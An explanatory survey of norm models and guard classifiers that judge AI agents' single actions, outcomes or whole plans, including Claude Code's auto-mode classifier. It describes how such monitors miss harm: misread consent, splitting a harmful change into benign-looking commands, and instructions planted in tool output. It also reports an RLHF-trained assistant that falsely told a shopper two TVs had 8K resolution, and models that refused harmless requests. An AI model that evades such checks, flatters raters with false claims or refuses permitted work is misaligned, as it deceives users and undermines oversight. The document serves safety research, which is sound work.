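# What a Norm Model Should Judge in an AI Agent: Single Actions, Outcomes or Whole Plans

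## What is a norm model, and what can it be asked to judge?

A norm model is a machine-learning model that takes a description of conduct and predicts how acceptable people would find it. Its output may be a label, such as "wrong" or "okay", or a number on a scale. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into software, have trained such models on everyday situations since at least 2019. Much of this work was motivated by the idea that a norm model could steer or check an agent, an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions in some environment.

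Everyday moral judgement mostly concerns acts that can be described in a sentence or two, but an agent's conduct is harder to divide into such acts. An agent booking a trip may open dozens of pages, fill in forms and pay for a ticket. A norm model could judge each of those actions, the situation they bring about, or the whole sequence. The verdicts can differ, so anyone who applies a norm model to an agent has to choose one of these or a combination.

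### How a norm model learns

Researchers usually build a norm model by having people label short descriptions of everyday acts, then training a language model to predict the labels. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took their descriptions from *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other well. Their models learned to classify situations from the strip as normative or non-normative, and the researchers intended this work as a starting point for agents that respect human values.

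Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, worked on a larger scale. For the commonsense morality part of their ETHICS dataset, crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios, each one or two sentences long, in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one and something not clearly wrong in the other. Other workers relabelled every scenario, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement, which left about 10,000. Another 11,000 or so, up to six paragraphs long, came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Every label records whether the narrator clearly should not have done what the scenario describes. The researchers then trained existing language models further on these examples. One of them, RoBERTa-large, got 90.4% right on the ordinary test set but only 63.4% on a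 harder set with fewer superficial cues, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements pooled from ETHICS and several other datasets. Delphi matched the labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. Those labels came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, so Delphi predicts the approval of a particular group of people.

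A norm model may no longer need special training. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, and had 555 Americans each rate 50 of them for appropriateness from 0 to 9. They asked general-purpose language models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the averages than any participant did, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since they had to predict an average while each participant gave a personal rating. Some errors were large. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, while the participants' average was 6.43. The models' errors were also correlated, so combining estimates from several models would not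 reliably cancel the errors out.

In all of this work the norm model judges a description, so the description must include everything relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their data, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong because the text doesn't mention a fire, though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Added detail can reverse a verdict. Delphi judges "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Wording alone can also change the result. A companion model in the ETHICS work, which scores how pleasant a situation is, gave 0.2 to a cup that is half full and −1.7 to one that is half empty.

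A person who writes a scenario for a dataset has already picked out the relevant facts. With an agent, the designer must decide which facts about the agent's past, surroundings and likely future to include in the description.

### Agents, states and trajectories

The vocabulary for agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its own behaviour. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the standard definitions. The small invented example below illustrates them.

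An irrigation agent waters a field from a reservoir that holds 100 units. Each watering lasts an hour and draws 4 units. A village depends on the same reservoir and is harmed if the level falls below 40. Nothing refills the reservoir in the meantime, and nobody else draws on it, so after *n* waterings the level is 100 − 4*n*. Fifteen waterings leave 40, which is still enough for the village, and the sixteenth leaves 36.

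The *state* is the environment's situation at one moment, which here means the water level. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, such as watering the field for an hour or waiting. A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions in one run: level 100, water, level 96, water, level 92, and so on. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent or someone else proposes before any of them is carried out, such as sixteen waterings on sixteen successive days. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it gives the probability of each available action in each state. "Water as long as the level is above 40" is a policy rather than a plan because the action depends on the level the agent finds.

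*Reward* is the number that a learning agent receives for a step or a run and that training pushes it to increase. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes that action and follows its policy from then on:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy and *G* the sum of the rewards still to come. (The textbook's general version gives later rewards less weight; the example below leaves that out.)

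Suppose each watering earns a reward of 1, and the agent loses 30 only the first time the level drops below 40. The first watering earns 1 whatever happens later. Its Q-value is 15 under a policy that stops at 40, one for each of the fifteen waterings. Under a policy that waters one more time, its Q-value is 16 − 30 = −14. The state and action are the same in both cases, so the Q-values differ only because of what the agent does afterwards.

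A norm model's verdicts can be part of the reward or a separate signal. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) kept them separate from the task reward and used both to shape the agent's policy.

According to the textbook, the state must also include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. The water level meets this requirement, because anyone who knows that the reservoir stands at 40 can work out what the next watering will do without knowing how many came before. A state description that mentioned only dry soil would not meet it. This matters for any *memoryless score*, meaning a score that depends only on the current state and action, because such a score can reflect the past only as far as the state records it.

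### What the model reads and what it judges

What a norm model takes as input and what it judges are separate design choices, though they are easy to confuse. The input may be the action alone, or it may also include the history up to that point or a forecast of what will follow. A *step judge* is a norm model that judges one action, however much history it takes as input. An *outcome judge* judges a resulting state, which it may observe or predict. A *trajectory judge* gives a single verdict on a whole trajectory or plan.

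In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) always asked a classifier to judge whether an action was moral, but varied what other information it read. Their dataset contains 12,000 short stories, each with a norm, a situation, a character's intention, one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and a likely consequence of each action. On the test set in which the good and bad actions had the most similar wording, the classifier was right 80% of the time when it read the action alone, 87% when it also read the norm, 90% with the situation and intention added, and 99% with the consequence as well.

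The last jump is weak evidence of better moral judgement. Emelin and colleagues attribute the near-perfect score to the story writers' tendency to give good acts happy consequences and bad acts unhappy ones. The label still applied to the action, but the classifier could get it right from the tone of the consequence. A step judge that reads a forecast may therefore behave much like an outcome judge.

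Step judges for agents differ widely in how much text they take as input. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) steered agents in text adventure games with a classifier that took only the word "I" and the text of the action. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used text games, but its classifiers took the scene along with the action and scored every option open to the agent for attributes such as killing or deception. On average, these classifiers detected 89.6% of the cases where the attribute was present, so their *miss rate*, the share of bad cases a judge lets through, was about one in ten. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good cases that a judge flags.

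Most newer step judges are guard models, which check an agent's next action and can block it. They usually label the action "safe" or "unsafe", which is narrower than judging whether it is acceptable, but the same two choices arise. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate phone apps. It reads the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and a running summary of the task, but has no access to the action's outcome.

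*ToolSafe* (2026) covers agents that call outside software tools, and gives the arrangement as a formula:

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

The guard *f* takes as input the proposed action *a*, the entire history *H* of earlier actions and their results, the user's request *u* and the tool descriptions *T*. The label *y* applies only to the proposed action.

The same model can do both jobs. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one guard model to check single actions before execution and to audit finished runs. Both prompts include the earlier interaction but differ in their instructions. For single actions, the instruction is "The interaction history is context; judge the action under review". For finished runs, the model must give a verdict on the complete workflow and, if that verdict is "unsafe", identify the first or main step at fault. Zheng and colleagues also mention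 Safiron, an earlier guard that evaluates complete plans before the agent acts.

| Judge | What it reads | What the verdict attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Emelin and colleagues, smallest input | The action | The action |
| Emelin and colleagues, largest input | Norm, situation, intention, action and consequence | The action |
| *ToolSafe* | Request, tool descriptions, whole history and proposed action | The proposed action |
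| Hendrycks and colleagues, pleasantness model | A described situation | The situation |
| Safiron | A proposed plan | The plan |
| Zheng and colleagues, prompt for finished runs | The full record of a run | The run |

The *ToolSafe* guard takes the whole history as input but judges one step at a time. Calling a judge "history-aware" or "context-aware" therefore doesn't specify whether it judges single steps, outcomes or whole plans.

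### The three judges at the reservoir

Suppose that each kind of judge watches the irrigation agent and reaches the right verdict on whatever it reads.

A step judge gives its verdict just before each watering. If it is given only the action, it reads "water the field for an hour" every time. That sounds harmless, so it approves all sixteen waterings. If it is also given the history, the size of the reservoir, the amount of each draw and the village's limit, it can count the fifteen earlier waterings and object to the sixteenth in time to stop it. The objection applies only to the sixteenth watering, and the fifteen earlier approvals stand.

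An outcome judge evaluates water levels. If it uses observed levels, it accepts 96, 92 and every level down to 40, then rejects 36, by which time the agent has already drawn the water. If it uses predicted levels, it can reject 36 earlier, depending on how far ahead the forecast goes. A forecast of one watering lets it do so just before the sixteenth watering, and a forecast of all sixteen lets it do so before the first. In each case it rejects the level itself, so it would reject a reservoir at 36 units even if evaporation had caused the drop.

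A trajectory judge gives a single verdict on all the waterings together, whether it judges a plan or a finished record. Given a plan for sixteen waterings and the figures for the reservoir and the village, it rejects the plan before the agent opens a valve. It would accept a plan for fifteen. If it sees only the finished record, it rejects the sixteen waterings after they have happened, which is too late for this run, though a developer could still use the verdict to train the agent for later ones.

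## How does judging one action at a time work?

A step judge evaluates each action an agent proposes, just before the action takes effect. Depending on the verdict, a fixed rule may then forbid the action, make the agent less likely to take it, or send the agent back to look for another way. Researchers first tried this arrangement on text adventure games. Since 2026, a version of it has also decided which commands a widely used coding agent may run on people's computers.

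### Jiminy Cricket and the subtracted constant

The Jiminy Cricket study (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a games company of the 1980s. The player types commands and scores points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking where something morally significant happens. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and lying as 1. Marking an act as bad means only that something about it is bad, so a killing is marked even if the story might excuse it.

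The agent in these experiments, CALM, has two parts. A small language model generates commands that fit the scene, and a second network estimates a Q-value for each one. The agent then picks a command at random, with a probability that rises steeply with its Q-value.

The judge was the RoBERTa-large classifier trained on the ETHICS dataset. It read each suggested command as a bare sentence, such as "I steal the purse.", and returned a score for how immoral that sentence was. The score changed the Q-value as follows:

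$$Q'(c_t,a_t) = Q(c_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a_t) > \tau]$$

Here *c* is the text available to the agent, *a* is the command, *f* is the classifier's score and τ is a threshold. The term in brackets equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10 and τ to 0.39, the value at which the classifier flagged 10% of harmless commands in a separate test. Because the agent's probabilities depend exponentially on Q-values, subtracting 10 nearly bans a command. If two commands had equal Q-values before the penalty and only one was flagged, the agent would pick the flagged one about once in 22,000 choices. But if the classifier flags every suggestion, all the Q-values drop by 10 and the probabilities don't change.

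The study's main measure, immorality, adds up the seriousness of all the bad things an agent does to others in one episode. It averaged 3.13 without the judge and 1.90 with it, a fall of 39%. The paper's text gives the fall as 64%, which its table doesn't support. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. Progress hardly changed, with agents earning 3.68% of the available score without the judge and 3.64% with it.

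This was a good result for a classifier that got only 63.4% right on the hard ETHICS test set. It was not much better on the games themselves, where it scored an immoral command higher than a harmless one about 72.5% of the time. A weak classifier can still help here, probably because the language model suggests many commands at once. When the classifier wrongly flags one, the agent usually has another to use instead.

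The results also depended on how the verdict affected the agent's choice. When the researchers subtracted the classifier's raw score, scaled by γ, instead of a fixed penalty whenever the score passed a threshold, immorality was 2.42 and progress dropped to 3.08%. They attributed this to noise, since every small error in the score then shifted the agent's preferences. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each immoral act, so that the agent had to learn from the penalty. Using the game's true labels instead of the classifier, this method reduced immorality to 1.26, compared with 0.13 when the same labels were used to change the Q-values directly.

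The 0.13 figure, at 3.52% progress, is the best result that step judging achieved in the study. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute what remains to acts the agent could not avoid, and they take the gap between 1.90 and 0.13 to indicate how much a better morality model could help. But *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) describes the true labels as attached to an action and its outcome in a particular state of the game world. A judge with true labels therefore has information about what a command will do, while the classifier had only a few words such as "I open the valve." Some of the gap probably reflects missing facts about the scene, which better moral judgement would not supply.

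The labels also cover somewhat more moments than ordinary people would consider morally significant. In the 2022 study, crowdworkers saw 210 labelled moments, each with the fifteen turns before it, and considered 81% of the moments morally significant.

These agents earned less than 4% of the available score, so their nearly equal progress is weak evidence of how much a judge would lower the score of an agent that played well. Expert players' routes to a full score averaged 14.12 on the immorality measure, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions on those routes were immoral. An agent that could finish the games would meet many more cases where the judge and the score conflict.

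### What remains when every label is true

Mujtaba and colleagues found a much clearer downside in the MACHIAVELLI games, 134 interactive stories in which the player picks from a list of options. They tested agents on ten of the games, using classifiers that took both the scene and each option as input.

They combined the judge with the agent differently too. They first trained an agent purely for game points, then left it unchanged and mixed its preferences with the classifier's at the moment of choice:

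$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The first probability comes from the agent's Q-values. The second is higher for options that the classifier rates as less likely to involve behavior such as killing. The agent plays only for points at α = 0, and only the classifier determines its choices at α = 1. A designer can change α without retraining anything.

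The researchers also tested an agent trained with the older method of subtracting a penalty from the Q-values of flagged actions. The numbers of killings below are scaled so that the number for an agent that chose at random is 100.

| How the agent chose | Killings | Points, as % of those available |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points only | 162 | 29.7 |
| Trained with a penalty on flagged actions | 102 | 27.7 |
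| Half agent, half classifier | 101 | 15.6 |
| Classifier alone | 50 | 11.9 |
| True label of every option | 30 | 13.1 |

The points in the last three rows are averaged over agents that each avoided a different kind of violation, so they don't exactly match the score of the agent that avoided killing, but the pattern is still clear. Training for points raised killings well above the random level. Among the agents without true labels, the one that killed least scored no better than chance. The older penalty method cut killings by more than a third and lost only two points.

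The classifier for killing caught 94% of the options that involved killing, but its reported accuracy figures imply that only about one flag in nine was correct. Killings are so rare among the options that even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false flag in a game mostly makes the agent more cautious. On a real task, false flags would block useful work.

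The last row of the table is the most informative about step judging in general. This agent knew the true label of every option, yet it still committed 30% as many killings as an agent choosing at random. Neither moral ignorance nor ignorance of the immediate result can explain this, because the labels already take into account what happens one step ahead. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that each option in these games always leads to the same next scene, so its label can be taken from that scene.

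Two explanations seem likely, though both are inferences from how the games work. One is that some killings are unavoidable. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer for tracing agents' paths and mention using it to find scenes where every option involves a violation. They also note that some scenes require a violation before the story can continue. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which tested a newer agent on the same games, made a similar allowance. The games provide no default safe action, so the study defined the safest option in each scene as the one with the fewest violations, even if that number is above zero.

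The other explanation is that choosing one step at a time can lead an agent into such scenes when it could have avoided them. Suppose a character can either join a band of raiders or stay at home. Neither choice harms anyone, so both are labeled harmless. If the agent joins the raiders, the next scene may offer three ways to fight and no way to leave. The label for joining was accurate, but it covered only that scene. To steer away from the raiders, the agent would need an estimate of all the killing likely to follow from each option, something like a Q-value for harm. Searching all of a game's paths for the one with the fewest killings would show how much each explanation contributes.

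Judging one kind of violation at a time also caused a problem. Agents with true labels for a single kind of violation still committed 82% as many violations in total as the random agent. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, and vice versa, probably because the stories often offer a lie as the alternative to a fight. When they do, a judge that looks only for killing will approve the lie.

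### A step judge for a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally requested the user's approval before each risky action. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had probably stopped reading them closely. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a verdict from a second language model (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

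Unlike the norm models described so far, that model follows written rules about what is dangerous and what the user has authorised, and was not trained on ordinary people's moral ratings. It is still structured as a step judge, with a long input. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's past actions, then judges only the agent's next proposed action.

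Anthropic left the agent's own prose out of the classifier's input, since an agent could argue that a command is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". It also left out the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When the developers put both back in, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with the other two gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

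The verdict comes in two stages. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. This second look can only remove flags, so it lowers the false alarm rate at the price of more misses:

| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
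| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' everyday use. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the 17% is rough, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. These rates are per action, so the chance of at least one miss grows over a long run.

A false alarm does less harm than it might, because a block doesn't end the session. The agent learns that the classifier blocked the action and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the user has to step in.

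#### Why it misses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. The developers tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found caused more problems than it solved.

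Anthropic's current rules are meant to tie consent to single actions. According to its *permission modes* documentation, to clear a block, a user must name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. The approval then covers that action once, unless the user makes it a standing permission.

Consent is easier to judge when the evidence is set out clearly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty scenarios, each with two permitted and two forbidden versions of the same operation. Only the evidence of permission changes. A refund, for example, is allowed while the user's delegation is active and forbidden once the user has withdrawn it. A judge that always gives the same answer therefore gets half the cases wrong. Two of the eight systems tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged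 all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which detects harmful content and does not assess permission, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

Those perfect scores don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because each test case came with a written policy and the relevant evidence, while auto mode has to find consent in casual remarks scattered through a session. Even with clear evidence, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests in a second set, taken from public examples of access-control software.

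Jing and colleagues also show how a high block rate can mislead. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed, structured review, it failed to produce a usable answer in about three quarters of cases. The system blocked the operation each time, so these failures looked like caution in the totals. Forcing the model to use the right format fixed the problem. In one pair of runs, the number of permitted operations that went through rose from 10 to 71 out of 80, and the system executed no forbidden operations in either run.

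#### Comparison with human reviewers

A 17% miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how well people do the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused a command that auto mode had allowed.

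The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Being asked about one small action after another seems to be part of the problem, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and only 3% of single requests.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic was evaluating its own product and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Each planted command was also visibly dangerous on its own, which is the kind of case a step judge should handle best. The result supports using auto mode in place of hurried manual approval, though Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes. The experiment doesn't measure how well either method would catch a harmful sequence of commands that each look fine.

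Evidence from real use gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

#### When the command doesn't show the harm

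Besides misreading consent, a judge can miss a harmful action because the command doesn't show what it will delete. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and the project's history. A judge that reads only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart, because the text is the same in both.

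They ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly would cause a specific harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent model ran with no approval step. The difference is only a rough estimate of the judge's effect, because the two runs used different software and the classifier was an OpenAI model rather than Anthropic's default.

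Giving a judge more of the conversation made it block more tasks, but didn't help it tell destructive ones from harmless ones. Wu and colleagues built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but in one task the command runs a destructive program and in the other a harmless one. When their own judge read only the command, 44.1% of the destructive tasks ended in harm. When it read the full dialogue, that fell to 17.6%, but the share of harmless tasks it wrongly blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%.

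Facts about the situation help the classifier more. In mid-2026 the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions to find auto mode's weak points. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more of these facts, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

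### Where does one action end?

In the text games, the format determines what counts as an action. An action is one typed command in Jiminy Cricket and one option from a list in MACHIAVELLI, even though a single option may cover an hour of fighting in the story. A coding agent has no such natural unit. It can send ten commands one by one, join them into a single line, or write a program that runs them all.

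In a shell, `&&` means "run the next command if this one succeeds". Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to treat commands joined this way as one action, so `make clean && make` gets one verdict, though it contains two commands. The instructions also cover actions that prepare for later ones. If the agent writes code to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the code. This is meant to stop an agent from hiding a dangerous operation behind a harmless-looking command.

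In effect, one action is whatever the agent submits for approval at one time. If the irrigation agent sends sixteen separate commands to water the field, the judge gives sixteen verdicts, each on a draw of 4 units. If the agent joins the commands with `&&`, the judge gives one verdict on a draw of 64 units, which would take the reservoir below the village's limit. The reservoir loses the same amount of water either way, but a judge that ignores history could object to the joined command and approve all the separate ones.

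The rule about chains therefore stops an agent from hiding a bad command in a long line, but it can't reassemble a harmful change that an agent has split among separate commands that each look benign. Wu and colleagues name this splitting as a possible attack on their own system, but neither of their test sets includes an attacker who tries it.

Judging a larger unit has a different drawback, because some of its operations may depend on results that don't exist yet. An optional feature called Code Mode lets the agent write a program that uses its tools. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs and, according to Anthropic, doesn't review the tool calls inside. One verdict may then cover a loop with hundreds of operations. In that case the classifier is doing much the same job as one that judges plans, though the documentation still describes it as reviewing an action.

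Some of auto mode's rules compensate for judging one action at a time by considering earlier events in the session. The agent may delete a computing job if it created that job earlier in the session, but it may delete someone else's only if the user names it. It may not run a forced delete on a folder that the command identifies only by a variable, unless the variable's value appears in the conversation. In both cases the classifier still judges a single command, but the same command can be acceptable in one session and forbidden in another. The classifier has to find the earlier event in the transcript each time, so a limit that a user sets in conversation, such as "don't push", can be lost if a long session is shortened to save space and the message that set the limit disappears.

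## What changes when the norm model judges the outcome?

An outcome judge gives the same verdict on a state whether the agent got there with one command or sixteen, so nobody has to decide where one action ends. But the designer has to choose whether the judge evaluates observed or predicted states, and each option has its own drawback.

A norm model that judges the observed outcome has little to guess about what an action did. If it compares the project folder before and after `make clean && make`, it can list the missing files, which the command alone doesn't reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point about Jiminy Cricket, where a penalty given after an act can take the act's consequences into account. But by then the files are gone, so observation prevents harm only if someone can undo the action or the agent first tries it on a copy. A check made after an hour will also miss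 a harm that takes a month to appear.

A forecast can arrive in time, but the verdict then depends on two parts that can each fail. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OOD-MMSafe*, define a function Φ that maps a model's response to its physical or social consequence, and they attach the reward to that consequence. In simplified form:

$$y = R(\Phi(s,a))$$

When the norm model judges the outcome, a forecaster predicts the state that the agent's action will lead to in the current situation, and the norm model judges that predicted state. Suppose the forecaster predicts 90% of harms and the norm model flags 95% of the harms in the forecasts. Together they catch 85.5% of harms, and even a perfect norm model would only raise that to 90%. Longer forecasts are also less reliable. If each step of a forecast is right 95% of the time and one mistake makes the rest wrong, a ten-step forecast is right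 about 60% of the time.

### Do language models judge consequences or wording?

A language model can both forecast an outcome and judge it, but it may skip the forecast and react to how the description sounds. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call this consequence-blindness. They built a test of 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background sounds either alarming or innocent, and a full answer would be either harmful or harmless. Each of the four combinations appears 150 times.

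The revealing cases are those where the wording and the outcome point in different directions. A model can answer a harmful question because it sounds innocent, or refuse a harmless one because it sounds alarming. These are the results for five of the twelve models:

| Model | Answered harmful requests in innocent wording | Refused harmless requests in alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 64.6% |
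| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3% | 5.3% |

None of the twelve models kept both error rates below 38%. A model that judged by wording alone would make both mistakes every time, so these models rely on it only partly. Wu, Quan and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse by increasing refusals. The two Qwen3 versions fit that claim, but four of the other reasoning models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless requests.

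The models do seem to encode information about outcomes. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests where wording and outcome agreed, then tested it on requests where they conflicted. The classifier identified harmful outcomes almost perfectly in the middle layers, but its accuracy fell again in the later layers.

Getting a model to use this information is harder. Training the same model on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences cut its rate of harmful answers from 60.6% to 16.7%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 26.0% to 53.2%. Training on ordinary safety reasoning had a similar effect, with 19.5% harmful answers and 55.0% refusals of harmless requests. Most of the change therefore came from the model refusing more readily, and reasoning about consequences added only a little.

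Wen and colleagues tested larger models on 455 pairs, each made up of an image and an innocent-sounding question. The danger comes from doing what the question asks about in the pictured scene. In an invented example, someone asks how to get a bathroom really clean, and the photo shows bleach next to an acid cleaner. Each model also answered an openly malicious version of the question, and the original question with a written safety policy for that type of harm. The table gives the share of cases in which a model failed to identify the risk at all.

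| Model | Original question | Malice stated | Original question plus policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Doubao-1.6 | 61.5% | 6.8% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.6% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because the researchers selected cases that leading models had failed. The last column is more useful for designing a judge. Adding the policy removed most of GPT-5.1's failures, even though the policy adds no facts about the scene. Each policy covers one category of harm, so it does hint at what to look for, but many of the failures seem to occur because models don't check for consequences unless something prompts them to.

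The same pattern appears in newer models that act as agents. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screens, on 600 office tasks in which no single page looks harmful. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

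General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. Claude and GPT models carried out the action in at most 3.6% of runs even without that sentence, though three of the five configurations tested also left much of the harmless work undone.

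Most of these failures happened even though the model could recognise the danger. When Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all the relevant pages and asked whether going ahead was safe, it told harmful versions of the tasks from harmless ones with a score of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. With only the page about the person or only the page about the item, its average score was zero. During real tasks, reasoning models often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. This is a good reason to use a separate outcome judge, as long as it gets the facts from every page and a direct question about the result. The judge would also have to forecast the outcome, because in these tasks the harm comes with the final confirmation, which the agent can't undo.

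### Rating a response after its simulated result

Forecasts by human raters are also vulnerable to influence from the AI system they are rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and training pushes the model towards responses that earn high ratings. A rater who has just read shopping advice has to guess how the purchase will turn out, so advice that makes the rater too optimistic can score well.

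Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two quantities. The *foresight value* is the benefit that the rater expects, and the *hindsight value* is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

*U*(*s*) is the benefit the user can expect from state *s*. The left side takes the states from the rater's beliefs *b*, which the AI's response has helped to form. The right side takes them from the world model's distribution *P*, which doesn't depend on the response as long as the designers keep the conversation out of that model's input. The world model can still be wrong, but the AI gains nothing by making the user more optimistic.

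Their method, hindsight simulation, therefore has the evaluator rate a user's interaction with the assistant only after the user has made a decision and the world model has simulated the result. The researchers tested it with assistants that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the user chose one of three options or none, and only the assistant could see the full list of features. Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose language model, served as both the evaluator and the world model in the main experiments.

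A separate score measured the true benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid. When the evaluator rated shopping advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. One assistant trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

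The researchers then had 200 people use one of two shopping assistants. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
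| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
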